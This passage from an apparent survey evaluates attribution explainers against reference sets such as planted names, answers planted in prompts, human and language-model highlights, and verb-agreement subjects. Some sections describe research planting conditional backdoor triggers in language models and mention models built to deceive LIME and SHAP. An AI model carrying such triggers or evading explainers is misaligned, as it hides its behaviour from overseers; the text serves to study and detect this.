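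When 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut the network's accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a name, the network misclassified every review with the wrong name. Accuracy on reviews with the wrong name fell by 4 percentage points even when only 0.1% of the training reviews contained a name and only 80% of those were in the matching class.

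The researchers could therefore adjust how strongly the network relied on the name, from slightly to almost completely. But partial reliance makes the reference set less certain. At 0.3%, the network still classified more than half of the positive reviews correctly despite the "negative" actor. In many of those reviews, the name probably affected the probability but didn't change the predicted class.

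Eshuijs and colleagues compared the score of a planted name with the score of a random name in the same review, and reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead of precision at $k$. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary name, so chance is 0.5. LIME and a new method, head-based token attribution, both did better than integrated gradients.

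An explainer can have a perfect AUROC and zero precision. Suppose it always gives a planted name a score of 0.2, an ordinary name 0.1, and five other words in the review 0.5. Its AUROC is 1 because the planted names always score higher than the ordinary ones, but its precision at $k = 5$ is zero because the planted name is never in the top five. A developer with a list of suspicious names could use this explainer, but one who doesn't know what to look for would miss the shortcut.

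Some parts of the network, called attention heads, push the output towards one of the labels. The new method traces their effect back to the tokens they read. It needs one run of the network, while LIME needs 3,000. It had an advantage in this test because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same planted names. They warn that in other cases it could highlight a full stop, since a language model may gather information about the whole sentence there.

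### Answers planted in the prompt

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, planted words without retraining any models. They asked five language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, questions whose answers the models had memorised, then added a passage with a different answer. For example, the passage might place Newport County football club's headquarters in Ankara when the model's memorised answer is Newport. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and "Ankara" is the reference word.

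The experiments compared four explainers: deleting one token at a time, integrated gradients, attention, and MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that most favours the given answer over its rival and highlights the tokens that head attends to.

Each method's score was the mean reciprocal rank of the reference word, which is the average of 1 divided by the word's rank. With one reference word, this equals average precision. For a single contradictory passage, the median score over models and datasets was 0.35 for MechLight, 0.31 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for deletion. Attention averaged 0.15.

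Sun and colleagues take the two higher figures to mean that the answer is often among the top three tokens, but a mean reciprocal rank of about a third doesn't guarantee this. The answer could be first in a third of the texts and far down the list in the rest. A mean of 0.345 guarantees only that the answer is in the top five in at least 21% of texts.

The study also included cases where a model ignored the passage and answered from memory. These serve as a control, because an explainer that highlights "Ankara" whether or not the model used it would do well on the first test. The scores of integrated gradients' top five passage tokens removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory, compared with about 20% for deletion and 17% for MechLight. This is possibly because integrated gradients tends to highlight a conspicuous name even when the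 model doesn't use it. Earlier planted-word tests could miss this fault, because they scored only texts in which the network used the cue.

All the explainers did worse on longer passages. When there were two passages, deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't remove this pattern. Sun and colleagues note that the models may use early and late text differently, so the explainers may not be the only cause.

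MechLight did best overall, but it needs two candidate answers to compare when choosing an attention head. The experiment supplies both, whereas someone with an ordinary question would have to guess the rival answer.

A reference set of one word is also too small. To answer "Ankara", a model has to connect it with the club and the question about headquarters, so it probably uses those words as well. Sun and colleagues examined cases where the answer was missing from the top five tokens. In longer passages, the explainers often highlighted names and descriptions next to the answer, some of which the model may have used. In shorter passages, the top tokens were often punctuation or words such as "The", which are harder to defend as words the model used.

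The method covers only short answers that contradict the model's memory. If the passage and the model's memory agree, the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

### Missing words and conditional triggers

Explainers seem to find added evidence more easily than missing evidence. In Zhou and colleagues' image experiments, explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar difference inside GPT-2. Using pairs of texts that differed by a known change in sentiment, they scored features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many more interpretable parts. The AUROC was 0.79 when the change inserted a sentiment signal and 0.52, close to chance, when it deleted one. A benchmark that only adds words therefore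 tests the easier of the two cases.

Research on backdoors uses much the same design as experiments with planted words. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a network give the output an attacker wants. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers of different colours, shapes and sizes in 36 image models and used them as the ground truth for evaluating seven explainers. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses triggers as the reference set that is otherwise missing.

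*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) extends the idea to larger language models, though it ranks training examples instead of words. Like a token in context, the trigger was meant to work only in certain prompts. It succeeded in 81% of the prompts where it should have. On prompts that contained the trigger but should not have activated it, the model's accuracy was about 94%. This kind of check, which was missing for the two-token rules, shows that the model had learned the condition as well as the trigger.

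The best method there estimated each training example's influence on the score of the model's answer. It had a precision of 0.95 for the top 5% of training examples and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.87. When the researchers measured influence on the training loss instead, the area fell to 0.48. Another method, which looked for examples with similar internal representations, had an area of 0.49. It picked harmless examples containing the trigger about twice as often as a random selection did, because it detected the trigger but not the condition.

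To test the reference set, the researchers then removed the 10% of training examples that the best method ranked highest. The trigger's success rate fell from 81% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. The method had therefore found examples that caused the behaviour, rather than only matching the list of planted ones. The researchers saw the same overall pattern in two other models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

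## Comparisons with references from outside the model

Readable models and planted words provide reference sets of features that the explained model used, or very probably used. Other studies compute the same scores against features from an outside source, such as a second model, human readers, a language model or a grammar parser. Those scores measure how well an explanation agrees with that source, but the explained model may have used different features.

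### The features of a separate decision tree

Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019), in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions*, adapted the gold set from the LIME experiments. They trained a decision tree on tabular data and took the $m$ features it used as the reference set. Ribeiro and colleagues had explained the decision tree itself, but Bhatt and colleagues explained other models trained on the same data: two neural networks, an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples.

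One of the datasets was Iris, which contains the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals. Choosing measurements at random gave a recall of 50%, so the tree must have used two of the four.

| Model explained | Random | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with sigmoid units | 50% | 89% | 64% |
| Neural network with ReLU units | 50% | 64% | 18% |
| SVM | 50% | 80% | 62% |
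| Nearest neighbours | 50% | 95% | 18% |

The reference and the explanation each contain two features, so recall on one flower can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. An average of 18% therefore means that for at least 64% of the flowers, integrated gradients returned the two measurements that the tree did not use. That is too consistent to be noise, but it is not necessarily a mistake, because flowers with long petals tend to have long sepals too, and a network can get much of the same information from either. If the ReLU network relied on the measurements that the tree left out, a perfect explanation of it would have a recall of zero.

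The choice of baseline may also have contributed, since SHAP scored 64% on the same network. Bhatt and colleagues used the average flower as SHAP's baseline, whereas integrated gradients usually starts from zeros. Sepals are larger than petals, so they can make larger contributions when the baseline is zero. The result for nearest neighbours is harder to interpret because an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier changes its output only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Bhatt and colleagues don't explain how integrated gradients worked there. If every score was zero, the order of the columns could have decided the recall.

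Small differences in these tables mean little. On another dataset, Communities, random recall ranged from 45% to 51% across the four models, although the tree's features should have been the same each time.

Bhatt and colleagues' own method, AVA, combines the explanations of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. When they applied it to integrated gradients, recall rose or stayed the same in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. With SHAP, recall rose in 17 and fell in three. They took this as evidence of more faithful explanations. But the tree's features describe the dataset as a whole, and combining explanations from several examples favours features that matter across the dataset. AVA could therefore gain recall by becoming less specific to the prediction it explains.

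The paper also plots recall against $k$, the number of influential training examples that AVA combines. The main experiments used ten examples, and recall levelled off after about eight. The plot is easy to misread as recall at $k$, but it doesn't show how many features an explanation should contain.

### Words that people highlight

The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes the usual ways to compare an explanation with human highlights: the F1 of the selected words, or the area under the precision-recall curve for the whole ranking. Researchers normally present these as measures of plausibility.

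*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) uses highlights from e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The texts average 21 tokens, and annotators highlighted 4 ± 3 words in each. Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, ten times with different random seeds and explained the network whose word scores differed least from those of the other nine. They compared six explainers: LIME, a version of SHAP, the gradient, integrated gradients, and both gradient methods multiplied by the input.

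The annotators highlighted words that supported the correct label, while the explainers scored words for the label the network predicted. With an F1 of 0.89, the network got roughly one text in nine wrong. On those texts, the highlights and the scores were for different labels, so a low overlap between them is not evidence against the explainer.

#### Agreement at k

To compare lists, Kamp and colleagues defined agreement at $k$. A word's relevance is the share of the lists that include it, and agreement is the average relevance of all words that appear in at least one list. Suppose two lists of $k$ words share $h$. The shared words have a relevance of 1 and the other $2(k-h)$ words have a relevance of 1/2, so

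$$\text{agreement} = \frac{h + (k-h)}{2k-h} = \frac{k}{2k-h} = \frac{1+J}{2},$$

where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity. Two lists with no words in common therefore score 0.5, and an agreement of 0.6 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2. Since the relationship is linear, the conversion also works for averages over texts.

Agreement tends to rise with $k$ because longer lists overlap more by chance. On a 21-token text, two random lists have an expected agreement of 0.52 at $k = 1$, 0.56 at $k = 4$ and 0.66 at $k = 10$. At $k = 21$ both lists contain the whole text, so agreement is 1.

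LIME and SHAP agreed with each other far more than any other pair, especially at small $k$. The pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient times input agreed least. LIME and SHAP also agreed best with the human highlights, and agreement with these highlights generally rose with $k$. Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether methods that delete words or gradient methods agree more with people. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the choice of $k$ may be one reason.

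Large values of $k$ cause another problem with human highlights. Kamp and colleagues ranked words by the share of annotators who marked them and broke ties at random. If the annotators marked only six different words and $k$ is ten, the human list has to include four words that nobody marked.

#### A different k for each text

A fixed $k$ can exclude a word that scored almost as high as the last one included, or include words with scores near zero. Kamp and colleagues instead base the number of words on the scores. They select each peak, a word whose score is higher than those of both neighbouring words and higher than the average score in the text.

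Take "The plot is not good but the superb music helps", with these scores:

| the | plot | is | not | good | but | the | superb | music | helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The average is 0.31. "Not" and "superb" are peaks, so $k$ is 2. "Plot" scores higher than its neighbours but below the average. "Good" has the third-highest score but is not a peak because its neighbour "not" scores higher.

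Leaving out "good" may be harmless for a reader, because "not" already points to the right phrase. But two neighbouring words can never both be peaks, which limits recall against a model's own reference set. If a model used "not", "good" and "superb", the peaks would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, while the ordinary top three would have a recall of 1.

The rule selected 4.5 words per text on average for SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Kamp and colleagues regard these numbers as close to the human 4 ± 3, and propose the rule for datasets without human highlights. They report how much it raised the agreement of two methods with the other explainers, compared with a fixed $k$:

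| Fixed $k$ used for comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gain for integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The rule gave no gain over fixed lists of more than five words. These figures measure agreement between explainers, so they do not show that the rule brought the explanations closer to human highlights.

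Much of the gain could come from longer lists. Two explainers that pick five and seven words at random from a 21-token text have an expected agreement of 0.59, compared with 0.56 when both pick four. This 0.03 increase is larger than either method's gain over a fixed $k$ of 4.

#### Testing the rule against shuffled scores

In a follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) added the missing check. For each explainer, they shuffled the scores within every text, applied the peak rule to them, and measured agreement between the real and shuffled selections. An explainer should agree with other explainers more than with its own shuffled scores. Integrated gradients had an agreement of 0.60 with its shuffled scores but at most 0.59 with any other explainer. Gradient times input did little better, with 0.59 for its shuffled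 scores and between 0.56 and 0.60 for the other explainers.

They then changed the threshold from the average of all scores to the average of the positive scores only. This shortened the lists to between 3.3 and 4.6 words on average, and every explainer then beat its shuffled baseline. The revised rule is better, though the ban on neighbouring words remains.

### Phrases instead of words

The 2024 study also tested whether explainers that pick different words pick the same phrases. Software split each text into short phrases, such as "the ships" or "are standing", and a phrase counted as selected if the explainer selected any word in it. The texts averaged 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases.

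Some explanation methods systematically select different words from the same phrase. The researchers looked at 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "a lady", in which both the gradient and gradient times input had selected at least one word. The gradient selected the noun in 99% of them, and in nearly half of those cases gradient times input selected the determiner.

With the original peak rule, average agreement between explainers was 0.61 for words and 0.69 for phrases. Kamp and colleagues compared these with random baselines of 0.54 and 0.57. Those baselines exaggerate the advantage of phrases because they were calculated for lists of four words, and the peak rule usually selects more. Their shuffled scores are a fairer comparison because they keep the length of each list about the same. Averaged over the six explainers, agreement with the shuffled scores was about 0.58 for words and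 0.66 for phrases. The improvement over chance is then about 0.03 for both, so most of the apparent advantage of phrases disappears.

Agreement with people was about the same for phrases as for words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made of pairs of interacting phrases matched human annotations better than single-word explanations did, though pairs that people considered plausible remained difficult to find.

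Punctuation made up roughly 10% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients and for both methods that multiply by the input. Kamp and colleagues think the networks are unlikely to use punctuation, since nearly every text consists of two sentences ending in full stops. They suggest that these methods may find the right area of a text but miss the exact word. Selecting punctuation will lower a method's score in any comparison with people, because the researchers gave all punctuation a human score of zero.

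They also speculate that integrated gradients and gradient times input are less faithful than the other methods, reasoning that explainers that work differently are more likely to be right when they agree. The planted-word tests on BERT give this idea some support, since gradient times input did poorly there too. However, LIME and SHAP both work by removing words, so they can agree because they make the same mistakes. The deceptive models described earlier fooled both methods by exploiting their reliance on removing words.

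### Which people, and which highlights

Human readers also disagree about which words matter. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on two sets of hate-speech annotations using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.49 for the highlighted words in HateXplain, a set of English social media posts with three annotators each, and 0.62 for a Portuguese set with two.

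Researchers must therefore also decide how to combine the highlights. Suppose one reader of a film review marks "dull", another marks "dull" and "weak", and a third marks "dull", "weak" and "ending". A majority vote gives a reference set of "dull" and "weak", while the union adds "ending". An explanation of "dull" and "ending" has a precision of 0.5 against the majority set and 1 against the union, even though the model and the explainer are the same.

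The choice of score can matter even more. Muscato and colleagues trained two versions of one hate-speech model, one on the majority of annotators' highlights and one on their union, and took the models' attention as the explanation. The majority version did worse than the union version (0.14 against 0.50) on a score that requires enough overlap between the selected words and the human ones, but better (0.75 against 0.24) on the area under the precision-recall curve. A model can rank the right words near the top and still select too many or too few. Muscato and colleagues argue against assuming a single correct explanation, and prefer to keep the share of annotators who marked each word.

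In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) scored explanation methods by their agreement with human highlights and by a deletion test. On HateXplain, the top words by attention had an F1 of 0.58 against the human highlights, compared with 0.39 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did better on the deletion test, where removing its top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.72, compared with 0.64 for attention. LIME had the lowest F1 on HateXplain, at 0.19, but the highest on posts that mix Hindi and English, at 0.45.

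However, Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate network for each explainer, so these figures don't compare explainers on one model. They rewarded each network during training when its explanations matched the human highlights. A high F1 may therefore mean that attention is easy to train in this way. That could be valuable to a content moderator, but it doesn't show how attention would do on a network trained normally.

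### Words chosen by language models

Human highlights are expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model for the reference words. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to rank up to 20 words in each text by their importance to the text's label, leaving out stop words such as "the". They used the rankings to test explanations of three other language models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which they had trained to classify product reviews, hate speech and fake news.

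Two annotators checked 100 texts from each dataset. The annotators' agreement with each other ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, and their agreement with GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, on a scale where identical rankings score 1. GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader. The check does not show whether the three classifiers used the same words.

The method that the paper proposes, DMDIntel, treats a model's internal state as something that evolves as the model reads. It fits a linear rule that predicts each state from the previous one, extracts the main patterns from that rule, and scores each word by how strongly it changes the state along those patterns. The comparison included integrated gradients, SHAP, and principal component analysis (PCA), which scores words in a similar way but takes its patterns from the directions in which the states vary most. These are the recalls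 for Llama 3.2:

| Method | Hate speech, $k=10$ | Hate speech, $k=20$ | Fake news, $k=10$ | Fake news, $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMDIntel | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

DMDIntel's lead over PCA shrinks as $k$ rises from 10 to 20. Joshi and colleagues point out that few of these texts have more than ten reference words, so two good rankings will both include nearly all of them by $k = 20$. The paper reports no random baseline, which matters a great deal for lists of this length.

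One of its examples is a complaint about a noisy phone, with ten reference words. The paper's printed lists for this review contain 21 different words between them, none of them a stop word, and DMDIntel's list for Llama has 19. Picking 19 of those 21 words at random would give an expected recall of 0.90, and the worst possible choice would give 0.80. DMDIntel's recall was 0.80 for Llama and 1.00 for another model, Qwen. These are the lowest and highest possible values, but they differ by only two reference words.

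DMDIntel and PCA also calculate their scores without using the classifier's output, whereas integrated gradients and SHAP estimate each word's effect on that output. A method that mostly picks words with distinctive meanings could score well against GPT-4.1's list without identifying the words that determined the prediction.

The methods ranked differently in a masking test. On hate speech, hiding DMDIntel's top words lowered Llama's accuracy by 45.5%, compared with 50.7% for integrated gradients and 56.9% for PCA. Across the three models and three kinds of text tested, DMDIntel caused the smallest drop in four of nine cases, although the paper describes it as consistently first or second. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to integrated gradients finding a few words with a large effect, while their method covers more of the words related to the label. They say that finding these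 words doesn't mean the model relies only on them. Recall against GPT-4.1 is therefore best understood as measuring how well a method covers the label's topic.

#### Checks on machine-made references

*Learning to Explain* (2026) also used reference words from language models and had two people verify a sample. Their agreement was 0.84 on film-review sentences and 0.64 on sentences judged for grammar. The published agreement for HateXplain, where people marked the words themselves, was 0.46. Part of this gap may come from the procedure, because people who check the same proposed answer are likely to agree more than people who start from unmarked text.

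The reference sets averaged 3 words for the film reviews, 15 for the grammar sentences and 9 for HateXplain. If a method returns five words, its precision can't exceed 0.6 on a film review with three reference words, and its recall can't exceed 0.33 on a grammar sentence with 15. Grammar sentences tend to be short, so 15 reference words may cover most of the sentence, making high precision easy even for a random list.

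*LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a similar procedure. It first compares a language model's choices with the human highlights in HateXplain, then uses small hand-labelled samples to design prompts for the other datasets. It keeps only texts that the language model labelled correctly. This removes reasons for wrong labels, but also tends to remove difficult texts. If the classifier under test gets a remaining text wrong, the reference still explains the correct label, as with e-SNLI.

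*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) keeps only words that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 selected, and argues that any remaining noise is unlikely to change the ranking of the explainers. That is plausible for random errors, which affect all explainers alike. But both models may tend to select words that sound like good reasons, which would favour explainers that return those words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls large language models competent proxies because they generate text in the same way as the model under test. The similarity is real, but even networks with the same design and training data can distribute their attention very differently, as the planted articles in beer reviews showed.

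### The passage that contains the answer

In question answering, the reference can be the passage where a person found the answer. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reference to test its method on 1,000 questions about Wikipedia pages. The explainers selected sentences rather than words, so $k$ is a number of sentences.

TokenShapley and ContextCite, the method that came closest to it, performed about equally below $k = 5$, and TokenShapley did better from $k = 5$ on. At $k = 5$, TokenShapley had a precision of 0.344 and a recall of 0.528, against 0.339 and 0.523 for ContextCite. The difference in precision amounts to 25 more correct sentences among the 5,000 that each method returned. Xiao and colleagues suggest that scoring individual tokens helps in complex documents, but a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

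The two methods also measure different things. ContextCite removes sentences from the page and estimates how this affects the probability of the model's response. TokenShapley looks for places on the page where similar text comes before the same word as in the response, so it can find the supporting passage even if the model ignored the page and answered from memory. That is useful for checking whether an answer is true, but it is an error if the goal is to find what the model used, and comparing the results with the labelled passages can't reveal that error.

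In one test, Xiao and colleagues did measure the effect on the model, by removing the selected sentences from news articles and recording how far the log probability of the model's summary fell. With 64 samples per article, ContextCite scored higher, with 1.38 against 1.01 on Llama 3 and 1.48 against 1.33 on Mistral. They note that ContextCite directly optimises this measure, so the test favours it, much as the labelled passages favour a method that searches for matching text.

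### The subject of a verb

Grammar can provide a reference that is much more closely tied to the model's task. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", so "keys" is the reference word. Every sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number, like "cabinet", between the subject and the verb.

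These misleading nouns make the reference more credible. A model that followed the nearest noun would usually choose the wrong verb form, and one that always chose the plural would be right only 67% of the time. The models tested were right in 92% to 97% of sentences, so they must have got the grammatical number from somewhere else, and the subject is the obvious source. The researchers also scored only sentences the model got right, which leaves out many cases where it may have followed the wrong noun.

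The main score was the share of sentences in which at least one of the top two tokens belonged to the subject. For a one-token subject, this equals recall at $k = 2$.

| Explainer | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
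| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit divides the output among the model's layers and tokens. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that also gives credit to whatever determined the attention weights. The random baseline is lower for BERT because its inputs are longer. They contain the whole sentence, while the other models' inputs contain only the part before the verb. The gradient found the subject in most sentences for BERT but was barely better than chance for Llama.

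Words other than the subject can also show whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "These keys to the cabinet are", "these" shows that the subject is plural, and an explainer that correctly reported that a model relied on "these" would lose points. BERT can also use clues after the verb.

Errors in the reference can also make an explainer look less accurate than it is. According to the paper, an earlier benchmark of this kind had used the first subject in each sentence as the reference, but in a longer sentence that subject may belong to a different verb. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 with that reference and 0.81 with the corrected one.

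### When an outside reference is worth using

The best argument for outside references is that they exist for natural text. Human highlights cover thousands of ordinary texts, and researchers can compare them with explanations of any model, including one they cannot retrain. Also, when a task can be solved in only a few ways, as with verb agreement, a highly accurate model probably used the expected words.

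Agreement with people can also matter for its own sake. A moderator reviewing a flagged post needs to find the offensive words quickly, and highlights that match human judgement should help. But overlap with someone else's highlights measures that benefit only indirectly. Kamp and colleagues cite a fraud detection study by Jesus and colleagues that tested it directly by showing people the six most important features and recording how accurately and quickly they made decisions.

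Outside references mislead when the model has odd reasons for its predictions, like the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". Suppose a classifier flags posts because they name a particular religious group, whether or not they insult it. Human readers highlight the insults. A faithful explainer returns the group's name and has a precision of 0, while a program that looks up insults in a dictionary, without running the classifier, has a precision of 1. If the classifier behaves this way on 30% of posts and relies on the insults in the rest, the faithful explainer's average precision is 0.7 and the program's is still 1. A faithful explainer therefore scores lower the more often it exposes this fault in the classifier.

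Researchers can check for this by including the dictionary as a baseline. They can also train a second classifier on the same texts, with planted labels that force it to rely on something other than the insults, and score the explainers against the same human highlights. A faithful explainer should then score much lower. If an explainer scores as well as before, it is finding words that people consider important whether or not the classifier uses them.
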